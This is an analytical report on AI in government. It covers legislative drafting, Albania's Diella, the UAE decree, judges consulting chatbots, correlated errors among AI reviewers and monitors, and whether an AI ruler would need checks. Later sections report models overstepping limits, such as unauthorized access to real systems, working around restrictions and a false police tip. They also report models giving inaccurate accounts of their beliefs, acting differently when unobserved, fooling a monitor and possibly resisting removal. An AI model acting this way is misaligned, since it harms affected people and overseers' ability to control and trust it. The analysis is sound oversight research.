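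On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November 2026. Unless a court overturns the ruling, a supplier that wants to keep a restriction risks losing far more than one contract.

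## The same AI models in parliaments, ministries and courts

A supplier that shapes the executive's main tool would matter even more if the legislature and the courts depended on the same tool. US purchasing deals have already offered the same models to all three branches. But these deals reveal little about what officials let a model decide. By December 2026, officials had let models decide much less than some governments' announcements suggested.

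### Bills

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI would help write and amend its laws, and hoped this would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In November 2026 the government was still building such a system. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary general of the cabinet, hopes to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. The system would look for gaps in the law, propose drafts for specialists to review, link statutes to court rulings and public opinion, and track how officials enforce each law. It would therefore be involved in the work of all three branches, although Al Hammadi did not describe it as deciding cases.

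The plan threatens fewer checks in the UAE than it would in most countries, because the executive there already makes the law. The Federal National Council can debate bills and suggest changes but cannot block them.

In the United States, individual legislators have used chatbots on their own initiative. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) gives three examples. In 2023 a New York assemblyman used a model to draft a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, and Congressman Ro Khanna used ChatGPT for parts of a federal bill. In 2024 an Arizona representative used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) states that about a fifth of state legislative staff reported using AI by the end of 2024, and another 40 per cent were considering it.

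Schneier and Sanders identify a 2023 ordinance on stolen water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as the first law written entirely by AI. Its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after the city council had passed it. The councillors legally made the rule by voting for it, but they did not know that they were checking an AI's draft.

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would forbid AI to replace human decision-making in lawmaking. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she told NPR. Legislators could still use AI for research and for help with drafting, but any law in which AI had replaced human judgment would be invalid. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval.

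Krell did not explain how anyone would establish this. A court would have to find out what happened in a legislator's office. The law professor Ryan Calo also warns that such a ban must be very precise about what it forbids. Legislators often adopt bills that lobbyists wrote, sometimes with few changes, and nobody treats those laws as invalid. But rival lobbyists at least write different bills, whereas one model might draft bills for both sides.

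### Ministries

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement and make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people get official documents online. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human still held the legal power.

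In a 2026 speech printed in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids, while people would keep the final decisions. The government has given conflicting dates for this. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports a target of autumn the following year, but in the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, the same minister promises a start "within the autumn".

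Critics have focused on the people behind Diella. 24 ore's *OCCRP* says, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula's (2026) *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* calls the project a smokescreen for embezzlement. If these accusations are right, the chatbot's title drew attention away from the officials who still controlled the contracts.

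The UAE has gone further in law. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports a decree, announced on 8 December, that requires human review of AI-generated decisions and lets federal bodies use AI in their decisions without amending each statute separately. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), an AI system may analyse a case and recommend an outcome but may not take over an authority's discretion. The level of review depends on the risk and on how independently the system works. If AI played a substantial part in a decision that affects someone's legal position, the authority must normally tell that person.

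The decree exempts tools that only produce text, analyse information or make suggestions, and cannot act by themselves. This is a large exemption, because an official who accepts every suggestion has in practice let the tool decide. An authority that refused a licence on a chatbot's advice might not have to tell the applicant about the chatbot. The decree would cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and the government aims for a 50 per cent shift towards them within two years.

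Some leaders consult chatbots directly. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that a model's answers should not guide government decisions.

### Judges

Judges have mostly used language models as advisers. In January 2023 a judge in Colombia asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's insurer could charge for therapy, and included the answers in his ruling. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots whether "landscaping" covers installing a ground-level trampoline. He published the answers in a separate opinion as a second view on the word's ordinary meaning, and they did not decide the case. In a 2025 dissent, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court consulted ChatGPT about what counts as common knowledge.

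These judges disclosed what they had done. Schneier and Sanders point out that other judges may not have to, so nobody knows how common the practice is. They are comfortable with independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but not with one company's product becoming dominant throughout the courts.

### How a shared mistake gets past every reviewer

A check works only if the person checking can be right when the person acting is wrong. If a Korean judge had to rule on those cabinet meetings and asked Gemini, the judge would probably get much the same answer as the president. That second opinion would add little, however carefully the judge read it, because it came from the same model.

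Suppose a ministry issues an unlawful order, and the ministry's lawyer, an adviser to a parliamentary committee and a judge each review it. Each of them misses one unlawful act in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss this one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three rely on the same analysis, that chance rises to one in ten, because the second and third reviews catch nothing the first one missed.

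Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose the reviewers reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest:

| Share of cases in which they act as one | Chance that all three miss an unlawful act | Missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09% | 109 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 6.04% | 604 |
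| All | 10% | 1,000 |

Even a little sharing greatly weakens review. If the three reviewers act as a single reviewer in only a tenth of cases, about 11 times as many unlawful acts get past all three as when they decide independently.

The table is too optimistic because it treats mistakes as accidents. An official who wants an unlawful order to succeed could run it through his own copy of the model and reword it until the model no longer flagged it. If the committee and the court used the same model, he would already have tested the order against their review, which he can't do with a human judge.

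### Experiments on shared mistakes

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other 71 models and about 14,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60 per cent of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On the 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

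Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, but so were accurate models from different companies. When a model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

This 60 per cent is a different quantity from the 60 per cent in the table. In a yes-or-no check, two reviewers who both wrongly pass an unlawful order must have given the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for such a check is how often they are wrong on the same cases.

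*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this more directly. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. In the main test of 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong on the same 51. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

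Kohli converts the overlap into a number of "effective votes". If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Taking the majority of all nine gave 72.0 per cent correct answers, and the best single model got 71.8 by itself. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

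In the simple model behind the table, the share of cases in which the reviewers act as a single reviewer equals the correlation between their errors. At Kohli's 0.39, about 4 per cent of unlawful acts would get past all three reviewers, 40 times the 0.1 per cent for independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. At those levels, about 5.3 and 3.5 per cent would get through. The real figures for legal review could be quite different, because these correlations come from judging sentences and product labels.

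The two studies differ on how much switching companies helps. In Kohli's test, pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more alike than other pairs, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* found a clearer benefit from adding a new model family, and its panel did better than any single judge.

A model also marks another model more leniently when the two make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 models on about 8,700 hard questions, without giving them answers to choose from. Nine models, including some of the 39, marked the responses without an answer key. The models also answered a multiple-choice version, which showed how accurate each one was and how similar its mistakes were to each marker's. Every marker gave higher marks to models whose mistakes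 were more like its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51 per cent to 41.

Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. All these experiments used models older than the best ones available in December 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued, another model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

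Some of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for everyone. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that one must choose how much agreement to expect before saying that models agree "too much", and that the answer also depends on which models and questions are compared. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty by grouping the sentence pairs by how much people had disagreed about them. Shared difficulty accounted for about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in the main test. Finer grouping raised this share, but at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained unexplained on every set of questions.

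### Do models favour their own work?

A court's assistant might also overrate a ministry's argument because the same model wrote it. The evidence for this is weaker than for shared mistakes.

Many AI models seem to prefer their own output when they judge text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges' choices with human choices in several languages. In most pairings, a judge favoured text from its own model or model family more than people did, even after the researchers subtracted the same tendency in six control judges.

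But a model may rate its own answer higher because the answer is right, or because it cannot distinguish the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to control for this uncertainty by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. This removed almost 99 per cent of the apparent bias on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a general multiple-choice test.

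*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detailed marking scheme does not remove the bias, which was stronger when the judging model recognized its own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies since 2024 and describes the effect as real but small, uneven and largely a matter of style.

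Governments should probably worry more about shared mistakes than about one assistant favoring another's arguments. If a court and a ministry use the same AI model, the court's assistant may miss a flaw in the ministry's argument even without such bias.

### People share mistakes too

Dutch judges shared the tax authority's harsh reading of the childcare benefits law without using its software. Judges and ministry lawyers often attend the same universities and read the same textbooks. The one-in-1,000 figure should therefore not be applied to human reviewers either.

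Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between four and six independent votes, which is more than the AI panel. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the study treats the majority's answer as correct, even when most people share a mistake.

Greater accuracy can also make up for lost independence. Three independent reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of unlawful acts will together miss 2.7 per cent. One model that misses 2 per cent would do better, even if every branch relied on it. But if the three reviewers each missed 10 per cent, the model could miss no more than 0.1 per cent to match them.

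Philosophers and computer scientists have debated a similar problem among employers and lenders. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the original worry in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes it, institutions that all use one model make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. The same people may then be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked people at random, almost everyone got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those may simply have had the weakest CVs.

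Raghavan has since become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely, and conclude that the practice is less harmful than its critics suppose. Their argument applies less well to checks between branches, because a court reviews a ministry's decision to catch the ministry's mistakes, while a second employer is trying to fill a job.

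Each branch could also give its copy of the model a different role. The ministry's copy might draft the order, while the court's copy looks for every reason it could be unlawful. This could help, particularly if the court's copy also had documents that the ministry's copy lacked. But rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation in Kohli's test, and telling the models to reason step by step made it slightly worse. Kohli did not test more radical changes, such as assigning the models different characters, so opposing roles are still a promising idea with little evidence to support it.

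The strongest counterpoint is that people still make the final decisions. In every example above, a legislator voted, an official kept legal responsibility or a judge signed the ruling. How much protection this gives depends on how often they judge cases without relying on the model. Suppose one model advises all three reviewers and misses 10 per cent of unlawful acts. If the judge analyses every case without it, and misses 10 per cent of the acts it missed, the share that all three miss falls to 1 per cent. If she does so in only one case in five and otherwise accepts the model's answer, the share is 8.2 per cent. Michigan's automated fraud findings suggest that human involvement may not be enough, since many were wrong even when an employee had played some part.

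### One update in every branch

Suppose a law lets officials stop paying benefits to anyone who "fails to cooperate" with an inquiry, and all three branches of government use the same AI model. On Monday, the model treats a single unanswered letter as a mistake. On Tuesday, the provider replaces the model with a version that does better on most tests but counts the unanswered letter as a failure to cooperate.

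The ministry's assistant starts recommending that payments stop. A parliamentary committee asks its own assistant whether the ministry is applying the law properly, and the answer is yes. When a claimant appeals, the summary prepared for the judge presents the ministry's interpretation of the law as the ordinary one. Parliament has not changed the law, and the provider may not know that it has affected benefits.

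A new reading of a statute usually spreads more slowly among people than through an update to a shared AI model. One official tries it, someone objects, and a tribunal accepts or rejects it before most other officials have heard of it. An update could bring the reading to officials and their reviewers on the same day, before anyone has objected or a tribunal has ruled. An update could also correct a wrong reading everywhere overnight.

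An update can also change which requests a model refuses. If a new version refused to discuss surveillance methods, intelligence analysts, the committee investigating their agency and the judge reviewing its warrant would all lose the model's help at once. Keeping a copy of the old version would only postpone the problem.

In the benefits example, all three assistants would agree, so nothing inside the government would signal a mistake. The claimant knows she only missed a letter and might insist on a hearing, but she may first ask the same model whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

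## Whether an AI ruler would need checks

Madison thought that only a government of angels could do without checks. He didn't need to pursue that exception because every possible ruler was human, but an AI ruler would make it worth debating. If engineers could build a system with none of the motives that worried Madison, it isn't obvious what the checks would be for.

### The case for one authority

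An AI ruler would have no personal use for money and no relatives to employ. In the economists' model, even voters who can dismiss a selfish ruler must let him keep 20 of every 100 units of money. A ruler that wanted nothing for itself would leave the public all 100, with or without elections. If it did not fear losing office, it would also have no reason to arrest its opponents.

A single AI system might also make equal treatment easier, because if it decided every application, people in the same position could expect the same answer. Dutch officials once gave a girl a smaller student grant because she could sew her own clothes. In *The Artificial Intelligence Influence on Structure of Power*, Nizov (2025) counts procedural fairness and better use of resources among the potential benefits of government by algorithm, although he expects it to weaken parliaments and the separation of powers.

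A single authority could also act quickly. Colorado took almost two years to correct a known error in its benefits software. An AI ruler could correct such an error within minutes of noticing it, and no rival party or second chamber could delay the correction. Hobbes's complaint that divided governments cannot agree even to raise money would not apply to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Suppose two countries would both be safer if neither built a new weapon, but each builds it because it cannot trust the other. A singleton could forbid the weapon and enforce the ban. Bostrom thinks it could also prevent a wasteful race to colonize space, or stop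 a small group with a decisive technological lead from using it against everyone else. He warns against assuming that a machine singleton would share the faults of large bureaucracies, including their tendency to expand their own powers.

The need for coordination is a reason to have one authority above all countries, but it gives no particular reason to merge the three powers inside that authority. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, which could have a parliament and independent courts and still ban the weapon. An AI that ruled only one country would not be a singleton, and could be in the same arms race.

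The better argument for AI government is that if institutions deserve obedience because they produce just outcomes, a system that demonstrably produces better ones has a claim to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this the strongest case. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by the wise partly because no group of people had ever had the necessary knowledge. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might have it, so those who share Dahl's view would need other reasons.

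### Madison's conditions without ambition

Suppose for now that the AI ruler has no ambition. The mechanism in *The Federalist* depended on nine conditions, and fewer of them would then fail than one might expect.

| Condition | Without ambition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody holds the whole of two powers | Remains | The same system can still change a rule while deciding a case, so people cannot be sure where they stand |
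| 2. Each branch has a will of its own | Remains | Copies of one model owe each other no favours, but they share the same weights |
| 3. No branch controls another's pay or tenure | Changes form | A model has no salary, but somebody can retrain it or switch it off |
| 4. Each branch has a legal means of resisting | Remains | Honest mistakes need stopping too |
| 5. Office-holders want to defend their branch | Lapses | Nobody's importance is at stake, so resistance needs another motive |
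| 6. Defences match the danger | Partly lapses | No branch is trying to expand, though its work may expand anyway |
| 7. Officials carry out rulings they dislike | Remains | Software might do this more reliably than people, if there were an outside court to obey |
| 8. Voters can remove their rulers | Partly lapses | The threat has no effect, but voters may still need a better ruler |
| 9. No one group is likely to capture every branch | Remains | A group would need to capture only one training process |

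The fifth condition causes the most trouble. In Madison's scheme, ambition makes officials dangerous but also makes them resist one another. An AI court without ambition would have no selfish reason to object when an AI executive ignored its rulings. Its trainers could try to give it a different motive, such as the respect for law that Hamilton expected of judges. That could work, but the court's independence would then depend on its training.

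A government's powers can also grow without anyone seizing them. Rost describes three ways this could happen to an AI with a limited mandate. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because the action succeeded. Or the limits of its mandate might be unclear from the start, since a system that manages water will soon have to make decisions that affect farming. Each step could look sensible, and the legislatures' decisions would be lawful.

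An AI ruler without greed could still be bad at governing, so voters would still need a way to replace it.

Locke's safeguard, that lawmakers must live under their own laws, largely disappears with an AI ruler. An AI that set a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would not be tempted to exempt itself, but it also would not have to put up with the slow travel it imposed on everyone else.

### Aims that nobody can fully verify

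The argument so far has assumed that the AI ruler has no ambition. Somebody would have to establish that a real system has none before giving it control of a country.

Ambition could arise as a means to another goal. A system told only to reduce road deaths can prevent more of them if it keeps running and controls more money and computers, so it has a reason to hold on to power even if it does not value power itself. Rost cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain symmetry conditions, the best strategies for reaching a goal tend to acquire and keep power. The proof applies to these best strategies, which a trained model may not follow.

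Anthropic has published case studies of models that, in tests, pursued a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In earlier artificial scenarios, leading models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so such behaviour is at least partly correctable.

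It is harder to know what the tests have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that there was no connection. Anthropic at first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated.

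In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and closer study suggested that they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this serious, and it now describes designing tests that reliably represent a model's behaviour in real use as an open research problem. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models' rate is a real improvement but still far too high for an AI ruler.

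The subjects of an AI ruler without checks would depend almost entirely on its aims, which nobody can verify. A defender of AI rule could fairly answer that nobody can verify a president's aims either, but Madison's design tries not to depend on them.

### A false police tip

An AI system can exceed its authority without having self-interested goals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

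In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it might have information and remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

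The model gained nothing by this. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In government, the restriction will often be a law or a court order. If a privacy law barred a ministry's AI from reading bank records to find benefit fraud, a persistent system might infer the same facts from a commercial database. Madison blamed encroachment on ambitious politicians, but this system would encroach by pursuing its assigned task too persistently.

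One report proves very little about how often this would happen. It is a company's account of its own product, and Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal harm. None of the models held governing power. The police tip is also a doubtful example of exceeding authority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its instructions banned several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions", so badly drafted instructions may have been as much to blame as the model.

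Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute. But the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off, a task very different from processing licences. For the September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents as serious as the break-ins, though its first scan selected only 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review.

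The October report shows that a lack of greed is not enough to keep a system within its limits, though nobody could calculate from it how often an AI ruler would exceed its powers.

### Mistakes with no outside corrector

Anthropic responded to these cases by warning the agencies and turning off live internet access for its internal evaluations. An AI ruler would have nobody above it who could step in like this.

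Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons. A badly run country may lose people to emigration, fall behind its rivals or copy a more successful neighbour. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so "all the eggs are in one basket". An AI that ruled a single country would still face some of these pressures, but they could take decades to work.

An AI ruler might still handle everyday decisions better than human officials. A system that wrongly refuses one licence in 1,000 leaves fewer errors than officials who wrongly refuse 20 and correct 15 on appeal. Having no one to correct mistakes matters more for rare disasters. If a government has a 1 per cent chance each year of adopting a ruinous policy by honest mistake, the chance of at least one such policy in 50 years is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). If an independent body stops nine in ten of them, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. An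 AI ruler without such a body would have to make these mistakes a tenth as often to be equally safe.

An AI ruler might need checks, but it would be a long time before citizens could learn this from its record. A ruler with a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without one. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 99 per cent. Citizens could therefore learn almost nothing from ten good years about which kind of ruler they had.

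### Whoever controls the system

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, asks when an automated system has power itself and when it is only a tool for someone else's. By his rough test, A has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. If the people who design or use a system can control it, they have the power.

This leaves defenders of AI rule with a dilemma. If a company or a leader can retrain the AI ruler or rewrite its instructions, they hold all three powers and have ordinary human ambition, so all of Madison's conditions apply again. If nobody can, the system can't be corrected when it goes wrong.

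A defender of AI rule could respond by proposing to spread control of the system, for example by requiring a legislature, a court and a panel of engineers to all agree before anyone changes it. That seems sensible, but it puts checks back into the constitution. The defender would then be proposing an AI that governs under human supervision rather than an AI ruler.

Control over a single technical decision can matter a great deal. Lazar mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Before such software, no single person could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS could affect thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

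### Disagreements that accuracy cannot settle

An AI ruler that could perfectly predict the effects of lowering the speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour might find that the change would save 40 lives and add 20 million hours to drivers' journeys each year. That is 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, for each life saved. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether the change is clearly worthwhile or takes too much of drivers' time.

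Lazar gives a real example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could tell people that they had been near someone infected, and seemed likely to help most if health officials could combine them with their own contact tracing. But that might have required a central database of who had met whom. Google and Apple controlled the software the apps needed, and chose a decentralized design that protected privacy but could not support the officials' contact tracing. Better data about the virus would have helped people see what each design would achieve, but would not have settled how much privacy to give up for it.

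Even if an AI ruler asked citizens what they want and followed the majority, it would have to choose the questions, decide whether a minority's strong objection outweighs a majority's mild preference, and decide what a majority may never do to anyone. People have argued about those limits for as long as they have had constitutions, and a ruler that gave the final answer would be taking a side.

### Being ruled well and being ruled with authority

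Lazar argues that public health authorities in a democracy should have made the choice, not Google and Apple, whether or not the companies chose correctly. In his view, power must serve good ends (the "what"), follow proper procedures (the "how"), and belong to people with the authority to use it (the "who").

A perfectly wise AI ruler would meet the first standard. It could still fail the second by giving people no notice or hearing, as with the farmer who was correctly fined. Even if it gave both, it would still have to meet the third. Lazar thinks power over other people always needs justification, because it limits their freedom, makes them less than equal to whoever holds it, and stops them from shaping their society together. In his view, a good result can outweigh those objections but cannot remove them.

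The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge. A dentist knows far more about teeth than her patients do, but she may not order them to have treatment. Rost also uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it.

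People who care mainly about results will find this unpersuasive. If an AI ruler would save thousands of lives, it may seem self-indulgent to refuse because of who would give the orders. They can also cite Joseph Raz's argument that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Rost considers this argument the most promising route to a legitimate AI authority, because citizens would not have to understand the AI's reasoning. But they would have to be able to judge its record, and a much more capable system could influence the measures they used.

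Citizens might also vote for an AI ruler, which would give it a better claim to rule than any conqueror has had. But Virginians had elected the 173 legislators whom Jefferson called despots, and a vote that nobody can reverse binds people who never took part in it.

### Calling an AI to account

Under Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct, others can question and judge it, and it may face consequences. An AI ruler would meet some of these requirements well and others badly.

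An AI ruler could explain itself at any length and in any language, but it would be hard to know whether the explanation was true. Anthropic's studies of Claude Mythos 5's internal workings weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. One automated monitor would have missed an incident involving the model because it accepted the model's written claim that the surroundings were simulated.

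Under questioning, Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see what it said. A minister might behave in much the same way. But investigators can restart a model at a chosen moment, change the evidence in front of it and see whether it acts differently, which no parliamentary committee can do with a minister. When Anthropic did this, clearer signs that the targets were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it. Such tests provide much better evidence than testimony, as long as somebody outside the government can get access to the model and its records.

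Somebody then has to judge the ruler's conduct. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. The secrecy around COMPAS was of the first kind, since its developer was protecting a trade secret and a law could have forced disclosure. People might be unable to follow the reasoning of a ruler far more capable than any human. Rost argues that the parts of accountability would then fail together. Overseers who cannot tell good performance from bad cannot assess an explanation or know when to impose a penalty. With a central bank, by contrast, a legislature can see inflation rising and replace the governor even if the bank explains itself poorly.

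Rost may overstate how much overseers need to understand. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Terry Carney did not need to be cleverer than a government department to see that an annual average could not prove a fortnightly debt. A court could likewise catch an AI ruler breaking a clear law, but it would find it harder to check a claim that some policy will prevent a war in 20 years.

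Rost also considers the objection that his tests come from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests: central banks do well, and sentencing software does less well. This only partly answers the objection, because he defines the system as having abilities far beyond any human's and then asks whether humans can follow its reasoning, so it is not very surprising that the system fails.

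Penalties have little effect on a system that has no career or reputation to lose. If it lacks ambition, it does not need deterring, and retraining can correct its faults without punishing it. But someone has to order the retraining, and it will probably not satisfy people who have lost money or liberty and may want to hold someone responsible. Any real penalty would have to fall on the people who built the system or chose to obey it.

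The remaining check is removal. Rome sometimes appointed a dictator in an emergency, with full powers for six months at most. According to tradition, Cincinnatus won his war in 458 BC within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than the people around him and had to go on living among them. A highly capable AI would step down only if it had been built to accept removal, or if some technical barrier stopped it from resisting. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee either. Rost allows that such a system might decide for itself to accept removal, because it governs better when people trust it.

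Today's models are easy to switch off. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports that Anthropic cut off all access to two of its most advanced models in response to a letter from the US government. The order worked because the government and the company were both separate from the models. If the same models had been paying pensions, hearing appeals and commanding the police, a country could have switched them off only if it still had enough trained people to take over that work immediately.

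## Proposals for dividing power among AI systems and people

A country that wants to be able to switch off its AI has to plan for this while people can still do the work. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, asks what happens when a single algorithm sets its own rules, carries them out and decides whether the results are acceptable. Lawyers and engineers have proposed several ways to keep a government from ending up with such a system. Four questions help in comparing them:

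- Does the checker have a will of its own, or does it depend on the body it checks?
- Would the checker make different mistakes?
- Can it stop an act before the damage is done?
- Who can change the arrangement?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes the broadest scheme. It would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and have all four check one another. Other proposals are narrower and easier to judge because they specify who could stop which actions.

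### Limits from outside

Rozenshtein says he is more confident in his diagnosis of presidential power than in his remedies, most of which are conventional. Congress could bar the executive from deploying powerful AI systems without congressional authorization and require a human to take part in critical decisions. It could also end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. He also proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and security clearance, to examine classified systems. Congress would reopen its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body it closed in 1995, and judges would get training and court-appointed experts.

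One advantage of requiring congressional authorization before deployment is that Congress can block a system by doing nothing. Congress normally has to pass a new law to stop a president, who can veto it, but under this requirement a president who wanted the system would have to persuade both houses. However, the president could also veto the bill that created the requirement, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a majority large enough to override that veto. Providers also replace their models often, so Congress would have to either approve every important new version, which it hardly has time for, or approve a whole category and accept that later models in it may behave quite differently.

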